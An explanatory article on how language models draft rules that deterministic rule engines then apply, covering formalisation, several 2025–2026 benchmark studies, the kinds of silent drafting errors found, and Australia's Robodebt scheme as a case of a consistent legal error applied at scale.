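# Provenance and Auditability of Model-Written Rules in Deterministic Software

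## What are model-written rules, and how does ordinary software run them?

A model-written rule is a rule that a large language model drafted, as text or code, whether or not a person later edited or approved it. A rule here is a condition and its consequence, written so that a program can apply it to a case. For example, a household qualifies for food assistance if its monthly income is under a set limit. Public agencies, insurers and banks have run such rules in software for decades. Programmers wrote them by hand from statutes, contracts and office manuals. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft one in seconds.

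A rule engine is software that applies stored rules to the facts of a case and returns a result. It needs no language model, and its execution is deterministic, meaning that the same rules and inputs always give the same output. A language model, by contrast, may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Organisations that want both the model's drafting speed and the engine's consistency split the work into two stages. People and models write and approve the rules in the authoring stage, and the engine uses them to decide cases in the running stage. The authoring stage includes formalisation, which is turning a text such as a statute or policy into rules that a machine can execute.

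### From a policy sentence to a decision

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, works through a one-sentence expenses policy: "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt."

Someone first has to gather the source text, which is trivial for the expenses policy but a substantial task for a statute. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a system from their firm, Aethis, that fetches UK legislation and official guidance from the government's data services and labels each passage. The model has to cite a label for every rule it drafts, and a later step checks that the label points to a real passage.

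Next the model drafts. Handschuh and colleagues give it the policy sentence and a small vocabulary. There is one kind of object, a claim, with one property, its amount. The model may compare numbers, and the only conclusion it may draw is that a claim needs a receipt. In plain notation, a correct draft is:

`NeedsReceipt(claim) if amount(claim) > 500`

The vocabulary is deliberately narrow because a draft in a general-purpose programming language could do almost anything, whereas a checker can immediately reject a draft that strays outside a restricted language. Other systems restrict the model in different ways. In the *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) pipeline, the model fills in fixed fields for conditions, exceptions and requirements, and each rule includes a reference to its source passage. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows ordinary code, but only in functions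 of 20 to 50 lines that fit into templates programmers have already tested.

For the receipt rule, a checker then parses the draft, confirms that it draws only the permitted conclusion, and runs it on cases with known answers that the model has not seen. If the draft fails, the model receives the checker's message and a request for a correction, up to three attempts. A draft that passes is marked "adoptable", which is only a recommendation. The adopter, the person or body that puts a rule into use, must still approve it.

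After adoption, software compiles the rule, which means translating it into a form the machine can evaluate directly. A single comparison needs little translation. Statutes are harder because they contain exception chains, in which an exception has exceptions of its own. Suppose an applicant must meet requirement A, B exempts people from A, C cancels that exemption, and D overrides everything. Simpson and colleagues' system compiles this into one logical formula:

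`(B and not C) or D or A`

An applicant passes by holding an exemption that has not been cancelled, by having the override, or by meeting the requirement. The engine evaluates each route separately, so failing one does not affect the others. The engine is built on an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist.

Finally, the engine applies the rule to individual claims. It concludes that a claim for 620 francs needs a receipt because 620 is greater than 500. A claim for exactly 500 francs does not trigger the rule, and the engine's answer then depends on a setting that is easy to overlook. FrameX, the rule language that Handschuh and colleagues use, can treat anything it cannot derive as unknown. To get a definite "no receipt needed", the rule's author has to declare that the engine's list of claims needing receipts is complete.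 Even a one-line policy therefore requires a choice of this kind at the authoring stage.

### Three ways to divide the work

An organisation could instead put the policy in a prompt and ask a model to decide every claim. Trooskens and colleagues compared the two approaches on 400 tasks from a benchmark that tests whether a system can choose the right software function for a plain-English request and fill in its parameters. Having a model write the code once used 9,600 tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. Asking the model afresh used 552 tokens per request, so the two approaches use the same number of tokens after about 17 requests. The finished code typically answered in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 2,004 for the model. The code also gave the same output every time, while the model did so 95% of the time, even with its randomness setting at zero. At a million requests a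 month, the projected bill was $555 for the code and $22,000 for the model.

Most of the paper's authors work for XY.AI Labs, the company behind the system. The comparison favors the system in one respect, because the break-even figure includes tokens but not the hours that lawyers, caseworkers and testers spend on a rule before an agency uses it. For a benefit rule, those hours could easily be the larger part of the cost. But the agency does this work only once, so if it decides hundreds of thousands of cases a year, it would still save far more than the work cost.

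Model-written rules have attractions besides cost and speed. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026), which describes a design for data analysis, points out that an analyst can read, test and correct model-written code. In that design, the model never sees the data the code will process, which matters to anyone who holds medical or financial records. An organisation can also change its model supplier without changing its rules, because it keeps the adopted rules, as Handschuh and colleagues note.

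Rules need facts, but facts often arrive in a doctor's letter or a photograph of an invoice. Trooskens and colleagues ran a second test on 5,680 invoices in many layouts, some of them badly scanned. Fixed text-matching patterns, with no model involved, got 20.3% of the key fields right. Ordinary code that controlled the workflow and called a model only to read the fields got 80.0% right, the same as a model working alone.

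That version is a mixed design. It still uses a model in the running stage, but only to turn documents into facts, and fixed rules decide what follows from them. The same paper sketches how a health insurer might use it to approve a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields: whether the patient has been diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar value, the body mass index, and whether earlier treatment failed. Ordinary code then approves the drug if the patient has diabetes, or if the body mass index is at least 30 and earlier treatment failed. It refuses everyone else. A blood-sugar value outside the plausible range sends the case to a person. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a similar split to check documents against an organisation's policies.

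In a mixed design, the code guarantees the same result only when the model gives it the same facts. If the model reads a smudged figure as 29 one day and 31 the next, the code will refuse the patient and then approve them, applying its rule correctly both times. Handschuh and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring the model to quote the document word for word for each fact and using software to check that the quotation appears there. They concede that a plausible wrong value can still pass every such check. Their results show why people accept the risk. Over a portfolio of 100 agreements, a model alone produced none of six exhaustive lists correctly, while the mixed design, which used rules to compile the lists, answered all ten of its test questions correctly. The reading was the expensive part of the mixed design, costing 43.6 cents once, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question.

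### Where such a system can fail

Code for a rule that comes from law or policy can be free of programming errors and still misstate the text. *Metadata-Driven AI* describes validated code as free of hallucinations, with any remaining error a programming error that somebody can find and fix. That description is too generous for such rules. Simpson and colleagues are more careful and separate three levels at which a system like theirs can go wrong. The receipt rule can illustrate all three.

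The first possible error is in retrieval. If the finance office lowered the limit to 300 francs in a memo last spring and nobody gave the memo to the model, the rule will use the old limit. The second is in formalisation. The model has the right sentence but writes "at least 500" where the policy has "above 500", so every claim for exactly 500 francs gets the wrong answer. The third is in execution. The rule is right but the engine miscalculates, perhaps by comparing amounts as text, so that 1,000 sorts before 500.

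A correct engine prevents execution errors but not the other two kinds. Simpson and colleagues state this limit plainly, even though they sell their system. To catch formalisation errors, they rely mainly on test cases written by subject experts, which a rule must pass before deployment. Their scheme takes the facts of the case as given. In a mixed design, the model can also misread the documents, and a correct engine doesn't prevent that either.

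### From Prolog to language models

The idea of running law as a program is much older than language models. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), the best-known early attempt, translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of logical rules. The Act's opening clause became a rule that a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom, on or after the day the Act took effect, to a parent who was then a citizen or settled in the country.

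The team had to change that version when they reached the next page of the Act. A later subsection covers people who are not citizens under the earlier ones, so the program had to record when each person's citizenship began and under which provision. Another section lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, which changes who legally counts as the child's father. The team therefore had to attach a date to "parent" and revise every rule that used the word. They did not try to define vague phrases such as "good character". Instead, the program could answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They regarded the work as an experiment and never meant to build a working service.

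Governments adopted the idea under the name "rules as code". The OECD defines this as an official version of rules in a form that computers can process and act on consistently (quoted in Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*). Simpson and colleagues say the movement gained institutional momentum from about 2020, with government-backed programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany. Encoding rules remained slow. In *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT* (2024), Perron and Logie, two Canadian government lawyers writing in a personal capacity, encoded a single statutory definition, "navigable water", which they picked because it looked simple. They had to compare the English and French texts, both of which are law, and split the definition into two scenarios, one for commercial or recreational travel and one for Indigenous peoples exercising constitutional rights. They then had to go back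 and mark the rules as subject to exceptions, because another section of the Act excludes certain waters. They concluded that encoding a law involves interpreting it, so legal experts need to take part.

Few legislatures could give every provision that much attention, and in *Rules as Code and Large Language Models*, Soni and Kennedy say people turned to language models because of the volume of modern law. In one of the 2023 experiments they review, participants compared model-drafted and human-drafted versions without knowing which was which. 78% preferred the model's version for simple rules, but only 37.5% did for hard rules. In another, Jason Morris found that GPT-4 could not write correct code for the encoding tool he had built, the same one Perron and Logie used.

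In November 2026, the conference of Germany's federal and state digital ministers approved a three-year trial of machine-readable law, due to start in early 2027 (Hesse, 2026, *Gesetze als Programmcode*).

### Where organisations use it

Experiments outnumber documented deployments. A Digital Government Hub report covers tests on food assistance (SNAP) and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, in seven states during 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o extracted rules unreliably until researchers gave it a hand-made template to fill in. It got none of the state-specific income and asset limits right without the policy documents, and supplying them fixed most of these errors. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but giving models templates and source texts is still standard practice.

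PolicyEngine, which builds software models of national tax and benefit systems, publishes a set of AI agents that divide up the authoring stage. One collects the official sources, another writes tests, a third writes the rules without seeing those tests, and a fourth reviews the result. In immigration, Aethis is running a controlled UK pilot in which its system prepares eligibility assessments and solicitors make the decisions. The health-insurance example above is an illustration, not a live system.

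The fullest account of daily use comes from tourism pricing, a less sensitive field. In *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a pricing system they built for a city-owned tourism company in China with more than 1,000 active pricing policies. A model drafts each policy as a tree of conditions with a price at the end of every branch. Software checks the tree for faults such as missing fields and contradictory rules, and managers review it before it goes live. Adding a policy used to take a developer about 20 minutes and now takes a manager about one. When an order comes in, the model extracts the facts, usually from a screenshot of a chat message, and also picks the branch that fits. Ordinary code then computes the total.

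The system handled 3,960 orders in the second half of 2025, and the order team shrank from between 15 and 20 people to three. Staff still corrected the item list in almost half the orders, mostly because customers' plans had changed, according to the paper. The team checked prices on 2,598 items whose order details agreed with the company's records. Every price the code produced was in an approved tree. The unit price matched the company's records 85.2% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues trace the mismatches to garbled screenshots and to discounts that depended on documents, such as a military ID, that the order did not mention.

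## Why can software that always gives the same answer still be wrong?

Determinism and correctness are separate properties, and each has a simple formula. Write E(r, x) for the result an engine returns when it applies rule r to case x. The engine is deterministic if, for every case and any two runs i and j:

`E_i(r, x) = E_j(r, x)`

Correctness compares the result with something outside the program. Write S(x) for the result that the source text, such as a statute or an insurance policy, requires in case x. The system is correct if, for every case:

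`E(r, x) = S(x)`

The first formula does not include the source text, so running a program again can never establish the second. For example, a program that refuses every applicant is deterministic. The second formula does imply the first when the text requires only one result, because a program that returns that result on every run must return the same result each time. Some texts have several defensible readings, and S itself is then in dispute.

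A well-built engine gives consistent answers and also computes exactly what the rule states. This prevents execution errors, but not errors in retrieval or formalisation. Simpson and colleagues, who built the Aethis engine, accept that a badly formalised rule produces "incorrect but deterministic results".

*From Question to Evidence* (Bray, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the software company MasterControl. Three small open models wrote database queries to answer 11 questions about an invented manufacturing database, such as how many approved temperature deviations occurred last week. The team ran each finished query on the original data and on four altered copies. None of the 330 attempts produced a query that passed on all five. Five attempts returned the right count, 17, on the original data, but the same query returned an empty result instead of zero when no records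 matched. Several wrong queries came out the same on repeated attempts because the team had set the models' randomness to zero. Bray and colleagues say larger models might well do better.

### A faulty rule that runs perfectly

To test exception chains, Simpson and colleagues invented a statute, the Spacecraft Crew Certification Act. Pilots must show flight readiness, which normally takes 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but they lose the exemption on orbital missions. Veterans with 1,000 hours are always exempt, whatever their age. Let A stand for having 500 hours and a licence, B for being 60 or over, C for an orbital mission, and D for having 1,000 hours. The correct rule is then:

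`A or (B and not C) or D`

Now suppose the drafter misreads the last provision. It comes straight after two provisions about older pilots, so a hasty reader could take it as a special case for them, one that restores the exemption to over-60s with long experience. The rule becomes:

`A or (B and not C) or (B and D)`

This version runs without an error message, and its logic looks sensible. Suppose a 25-year-old with 1,500 flight hours and no licence applies for a suborbital mission. A is false because the applicant has no licence, B is false because of the applicant's age, and D is true. The correct rule accepts the applicant because of D. In the faulty rule, D counts only together with B, so all three routes fail and the engine refuses the applicant every time it runs.

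Four true-or-false conditions give 16 combinations. The two rules can disagree only when D is true and every route in the faulty rule fails, which requires A and B to be false. C can be true or false, so the rules disagree on two of the 16 combinations, shown in the first two rows below.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | Correct rule | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, suborbital | no | no | no | yes | accept | refuse |
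| 25, 1,500 hours, no licence, orbital | no | no | yes | yes | accept | refuse |
| 62, 1,500 hours, no licence, orbital | no | yes | yes | yes | accept | accept |
| 25, 700 hours, licence, suborbital | yes | no | no | no | accept | accept |
| 40, 300 hours, no licence, suborbital | no | no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The error rate depends on who applies, so it isn't simply two in 16. If one applicant in a thousand is a younger veteran without a licence, the faulty rule decides 99.9% of cases correctly but is wrong for every one of those veterans. A tester who tries the veteran provision on a 62-year-old will see the right answer and may well test it no further.

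### Random errors and fixed errors

A model that decides cases one by one can make random errors, getting a case wrong on one run and right on the next. Running each case several times and taking the majority answer reduces these errors. If a model errs on 10% of runs, and the errors are independent, the majority of three runs is wrong only 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five only 0.9%. Disagreement between runs also shows which cases a person should check.

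Neither remedy works on the faulty spacecraft rule. It makes the same errors every time, so a hundred runs all give the same wrong answer for the younger veteran. An applicant who asks the office to run the case again gets the same refusal. To expose the fault, somebody has to compare the result with an independent answer, such as a lawyer's own reading of the statute. They also have to check a case that the fault affects. If it affects one case in a thousand, a random sample of 300 decisions has only about a 26% chance of including one.

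Models can also repeat the same error every time. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, failed seven of the spacecraft scenarios when Simpson and colleagues had it decide cases directly. They ran each of the seven ten times, and it gave no correct answer in 70 attempts. They calculated with 95% confidence that its chance of success on any one attempt was below 4.2%. A majority vote across repeated runs would still have produced every wrong refusal. One of the seven scenarios involved a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, and most of the models they tested wrongly treated the veteran exemption as dependent on age. The faulty rule above contains the same mistake.

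A large advantage of written rules is that someone can find a mistake and correct it for everybody. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which describes a system that applies model-written Python rules to records of company founders, argues that when a rule gives an unexpected result, a programmer can read it, change it and run it again. In the spacecraft example, the repair is to delete "B and" from the last bracket. If the agency has kept its old cases, it can rerun them all and list every person whose result changes. Changing a prompt to correct a model's judgement is far less predictable. When Simpson and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption independently, its wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but its wrongful acceptances rose from none to 20.

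So a fixed error is worse while it lasts and easier to put right afterwards. Which matters more depends on how soon anyone notices.

### What the Aethis benchmark measured

Those runs came from a larger comparison between the Aethis engine and models that read the law and decide each case themselves. Simpson and colleagues wrote 225 scenarios in four areas: 56 on the knowledge test for British citizenship, 43 on its English-language requirement, 68 on the spacecraft statute, and 58 on an invented construction insurance policy modelled on London market wording. Each model received the full text and the facts of the case as labelled fields. It answered every scenario three times, and the majority answer counted. Eight models took part, though not all in every area.

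The leading models tested on the two immigration areas made no mistakes there. Their results differed on the spacecraft statute, which has a chain of exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 62, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got all 68. GPT-5.4 missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios. Every error in the March runs went against the applicant or claimant.

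In April the team repeated part of the test with the same prompt and the same model names. Claude Opus 4.6 now got 67 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right, and GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the insurance policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. Neither company had announced a new version. The team could not retest another model, GPT-5.3, because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

Sonnet's change of two scenarios could easily be chance, but the change in Opus could not, because it had failed the same seven scenarios on all 70 attempts a month earlier. A difference in the test software is harder to rule out. Simpson and colleagues say they kept it the same, but they had already corrected one score because their software cut off some answers, and they withdrew another result they could not reproduce. The models are no longer current, so their error rates are of little use today. Drift still matters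 to anyone who has a hosted model decide cases, because the model may have changed under the same name since last month's test. An adopted rule does not change when the model does, and the engine gave the same answers in April as in March.

The engine also agreed with the expected result in all 225 scenarios. It ran on what the paper calls gold-standard rule fixtures, which are reference rules that the team wrote and fixed before the test, without a language model drafting them. The team also scored every system by its agreement with those same rules. For the citizenship test, a short program computed all 56 expected answers from the team's own formula. A perfect score therefore shows that the engine executes a given rule correctly, but it does not show whether a language model can write a faithful rule. The expected answers for the insurance policy could also be wrong, because the lead author,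 who is not a lawyer, wrote them and no insurance specialist checked them.

A second test came closer to real use. Simpson and colleagues took nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks written by other researchers. The tasks included deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay and whether a contract clause sets damages in advance. This time, their system used a model to draft the rules from the published task descriptions and a handful of test cases for each task. A model then read each case and filled in the facts, and the engine applied the rule. The system got 900 of 949 cases right, or 94.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 871 right when it decided alone, and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, got 879.

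The team picked three of the tasks because their rules combine several conditions. Those three made up only 99 of the 949 cases but accounted for 21 of the engine's 29 extra correct answers over Sonnet and 8 of its 21 over Opus. On one of them, about a clause in loan agreements, the engine got all 27 cases right and Sonnet alone got 16. The team also refined its guidance for those three tasks while it could see the test cases. On the other six tasks, chosen at random, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was too small to rule out chance. GPT-5.4 did much worse, with 595 correct, largely because of the prompt. Its accuracy on one task rose from 54% to 93% when the team removed the worked examples.

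The engine presumably executed correctly throughout, so each of the 49 errors came from either an unfaithful rule or the model misreading the facts. The published totals do not separate the two. Simpson and colleagues point to the reading step for the six tasks that depend on a single judgement, where the engine does little except pass on the model's answer. These tasks accounted for 46 of the errors.

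All three authors belong to Aethis, the firm that develops the engine. They have published the scenarios, prompts and individual results, so others can check the comparison. Their commercial interest affects the choice of tasks and emphasis more than the arithmetic, and they disclose the main weaknesses. The case for deterministic execution follows from how such an engine works and does not depend on their numbers. Claims about how faithful model-written rules are would need new data, which the 225 scenarios do not provide.

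### Hidden sources of variation

The formula for determinism holds only if x contains everything that affects the result. Working software often relies on things that nobody listed as inputs, so it can give different answers to what looks like the same case.

The order of the rules can affect the answer, because many engines go down a list and stop at the first rule that fits. Suppose one rule refuses unlicensed pilots on orbital missions and a later one accepts anyone with 1,000 hours. An unlicensed pilot with 1,000 hours who applies for an orbital mission fits both, so whichever rule comes first decides the case. If the engine loads its rules from a database that does not guarantee their order, the answer can change after a restart. The spacecraft formula avoids this problem because conditions joined by "or" give the same result in any order.

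Dates cause trouble because programs tend to look up today's date. A pilot who turns 60 on Thursday gets one result on Wednesday and another on Friday from the same application form. A period can also be ambiguous, and Bray and colleagues give the example of "last week", which can mean the previous calendar week or the past seven days. Making the decision date an explicit input fixes the first problem, and defining the period in the rule fixes the second.

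Rounding matters near a threshold. A pilot with 499.96 hours fails the 500-hour test, but passes if an earlier step has rounded the total to one decimal place. Computers also store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the order of addition can change a sum. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A rule that tests for "more than 0.6" will treat the two sums differently. According to Bray and colleagues, an approximation that shifts a value by at most η cannot change the result if the value lies more than η from the threshold. With a possible error of 0.05 hours, only pilots with between 499.95 and 500.05 hours could get a different result.

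Data can also change between runs. If a rule looks up an applicant's income in a live tax database, a correction to the tax record can change the result even if the case file stays the same. To promise an exact replay, Bray and colleagues have to hold constant the data, who may see them, the definitions, the policy that selects a program, the programs and their calculation routines, the conventions for numbers and ordering, and the form of the output.

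Deterministic software can also give wrong answers because of its settings. *Maat* (2026) describes a deterministic checker for the work of several cooperating AI agents. In two of its test episodes, the active rules did not match the situation they were supposed to judge, so the engine ran as designed but produced false or useless findings. *Maat* concludes that a test should cover the engine and its configuration together, and that a lack of findings means little until someone has tried the rule on realistic data. It also warns against software that treats a reordered list as a changed one.

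The largest source of variation is in mixed designs, where a language model still reads documents while the software runs and may extract different facts from the same page. An organisation can store the extracted facts and reuse them when it reruns the case. This keeps the answer the same, but it also preserves any errors from the first reading.

### Robodebt

The best-documented case of fixed rules applying a legal error to a whole population is Robodebt, an automated system whose rules were designed by people without a language model. The Australian government used it between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover what it took to be overpaid social security benefits.

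*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes how it worked. The system spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared that average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the system treated the person as having under-reported. The person was then asked for evidence to the contrary, and anyone who failed to provide it received a demand for repayment.

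The law required a different calculation. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021) explains that benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, so someone with irregular work could be entitled to different amounts at different times. The two calculations agree throughout the year only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half, and reports all of it truthfully. Averaging the A$13,000 total over the year gives A$500 a fortnight. For each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, the system compares A$500 with a reported income of zero, so it wrongly infers a total of A$6,500 in unreported earnings.

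The fault was therefore consistent, like the one in the spacecraft rule. It affected people with casual, part-time or seasonal work but not those with regular wages. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry wrote in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. People could clear themselves with payslips or bank statements, but some demands covered periods several years earlier, and many people struggled to find the documents.

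By the court's figures, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a phrase that the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* repeats.

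According to Royal Commission findings in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation. A note to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month left out averaging and said no legislation was necessary. By May 2017, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the government neither challenged the rulings in court nor changed the rule. That year, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally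 misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another official misled colleagues while the proposal was being prepared. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

The government stopped averaging in November 2019, two months after its chief legal adviser said that aspects of the practice were unlawful. Because the error was consistent, the government could correct it for everyone. It withdrew all the debts that rested on averaging and promised refunds. It had repaid A$707.9 million by the time of the first class-action settlement in 2021, which added A$112 million. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement, which provides up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation for registered claimants. The New Daily (2026) reports that there are about 125,000 of these claimants and that the total cost to the government is more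 than A$2.4 billion. Refunds could not undo all the harm. The 2026 settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, where a Robodebt had contributed to the death.

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, use Robodebt to explain why encoded law needs two kinds of validation. The first checks whether the code follows the conventions of its programming language. The second, which they call legal alignment, checks whether the code matches the meaning that courts give to the statute. Robodebt could have passed the first and still failed the second. They describe its legal errors as inadvertent, but that is hard to maintain now that the early legal advice is public. That advice also limits the comparison with model-written rules. When a model misreads a statute, a careful reviewer still has to discover the error, whereas lawyers had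 identified Robodebt's problem before the system started, and officials went ahead.

In a more recent Australian case, Parliament changed the law in 2022 to give officials more discretion over whether to stop the payments of job seekers who had missed appointments or other obligations. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that nobody updated the largely automated system that handled those cases, and it kept applying the old procedure for more than two years. Information Age puts the number of job seekers who unlawfully lost their benefits at 1,009. The Ombudsman's report, which Austaxpolicy summarises, is subtitled "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't". In the notation above, S had changed and r had not, so tests based on the old law would still have passed.

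## What mistakes do language models make when they write rules?

A correct engine applies whatever rule it receives, so a drafting mistake does most harm when nobody notices it before the engine starts applying the rule to cases. The table below sorts the known mistakes by how hard they are to notice. The last three kinds are silent errors, which are faults in rules that read plausibly and run without an error message.

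| Fault | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | A missing bracket | The software rejects the rule |
| Invented function | A call to a licence check that does not exist | The rule stops with an error |
| Unworkable rule | A login requirement that blocks the login tools | The rule refuses everyone, or never applies |
| Missing exception or clause | A rule without the source's "except where" | Only people in the excepted group get wrong results |
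| Wrong threshold or date | A rate that runs three months too long | Only cases near the limit, or in those months, go wrong |
| Wrong meaning | Distance along the ground instead of through space | The results look normal |

The studies that counted these mistakes differed in their models, source texts and rule languages. Their percentages therefore show that each mistake occurs, but not which mistakes are most common overall.

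### Code that does not run

Syntax errors are found immediately, because software cannot run code that breaks the grammar of its language. They are common when a model has seen little of that language. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) tested models on Catala, a programming language designed to follow the structure of legal texts. Lawyers and programmers had translated French provisions on housing benefit, family allowances, inheritance and income tax into Catala by hand. The benchmark pairs each provision with its translation, using 416 pairs for training, 86 for tuning and 89 for testing. The models also received the definitions that each translation relies on, so they did not have to invent names for legal concepts.

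Models write far less invalid code once they have seen enough Catala. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had probably seen none before, and without examples only 2.2% of its answers were valid code. With one example, 46.1% were valid, and with 16 examples, 88.8% were. The best of the smaller open models, which the team trained on the 416 pairs, reached 93.3%.

Invented functions are nearly as easy to catch. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes a driving rule in which GPT-4 called `ValidLicenseQ`, a function that does not exist. The code could not run as written, so the mistake was easy to find. A restricted vocabulary, like the one for the receipt rule, prevents this kind of mistake.

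### Rules that run but cannot work

A rule can use correct grammar and real names and still be useless. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its system turns a written policy into rules for an AI customer-service agent. The agent calls tools, which are software functions such as "look up a booking" or "change a flight". A rule engine checks each call against the rules before allowing or refusing it. The two main policies, for an airline and a retailer, come from τ²-bench, a public set of customer-service tests.

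Each rule has a condition, a list of tools it covers, and the policy sentence it is based on. Some rules block a tool while the condition holds, and others block it until the condition holds. The model has to pick conditions from a list that a person prepared.

Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model that a company can run on its own servers, read each policy five times. It drafted 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the retailer. Software then compared each candidate with the list of tools and the information each tool takes. The software repaired or rejected 29 of the airline candidates (36.7%) and 7 of the retail ones (13.2%).

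| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the very tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's approval for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The condition needs information that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing in the system can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, with no basis for narrowing it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

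The most damaging draft rule came from a sentence in the retail policy that requires the agent to "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation". The model's rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two lookup tools customers use to log in, one that searches by email and one by name and postcode. Nobody could have logged in, so every conversation would have failed. The corrected rule still requires login but exempts those two tools.

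The airline drafts had different problems. One required the customer's approval before the agent used any of eight tools that only look things up or do calculations, so the agent would have needed permission to check a flight's status. Others attached a condition about travel insurance to the tool for changing flights. That tool never receives the information needed to check the condition, so these rules would have blocked all flight changes. The model also drafted a login requirement for the airline, whose system has no login tool.

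The model read each policy five times, and these percentages count every draft, so a faulty rule repeated in several readings was counted each time. After merging duplicates and dropping the few rules that appeared in only a minority of readings, the system put 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules into use.

Yu and colleagues then sampled a new set of drafts and compiled it with and without the checks. With every check on, the system issued eight airline rules and four retail rules, all workable. With every check off, it issued 14 airline rules, eight of them unworkable, and five retail rules, three of them unworkable. The login deadlock also returned. The clean result with the checks on was almost guaranteed, because the team's test for unworkable rules covers three of the defects that the checks remove. The result without the checks is more informative, since most of the rules in both sets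 were unworkable.

A larger commercial model seems to have made fewer structural mistakes than Gemma, but it still made some. Of the 91 candidate rules it drafted for the airline tools, six needed information that the tool does not take. It also wrote a rule that required a login for all 14 airline tools. That rule passed the first round of checks and would have refused every call if a second check had not removed it when the rules were loaded.

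The small model's rules were useful once checked. Yu and colleagues used a separate, hand-written set of rules to judge the agent's changes to bookings, orders and accounts. The share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% without any rule engine to 2.6% with the ten rules for the airline agent, and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, because the engine refused so many, yet it completed more of its tasks. It completed 47.6% of them under the small model's rules, 46.4% under the larger model's and 42.8% under the hand-written ones. With only 50 airline tasks, these gaps are too small to rank the three. Yu and colleagues work for Corners, the company that owns the system, and have published the rules and counts but not the software.

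### Missing exceptions and missing clauses

A rule that omits an exception still gives the right answer for everyone the exception does not cover, which may be nearly everyone. Lorenzo and colleagues show a French provision that introduces an exception with the words "sauf s'il s'agit" ("except in the case of"). The model's code left out the exception and added a date condition that appears nowhere in the text. The code also had a syntax error, so the software would have rejected it. With correct syntax, it would have run without an error message to reveal the missing exception.

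*Executable Governance for AI* compared whole rules, field by field, with human-written ones. Its pipeline, Policy→Tests, extracted 427 distinct rules from four documents: part of the EU's AI Act, a US framework for managing AI risks, the US health-privacy rule and Microsoft's internal AI standard. Two people independently wrote rules for a sample of passages, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

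The pipeline was good at finding passages that impose a duty, scoring between 0.75 and 0.84 out of 1, depending on the document, on a measure that penalises both missed passages and false finds. It was much worse at filling in the rules. The average similarity between its fields and the human ones was only 0.24 to 0.30. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 mini scored 0.36, and 0.39 after a model reviewed and repaired the drafts. The paper says its rules closely match strong human baselines, which is true of finding passages but hard to reconcile with these field scores.

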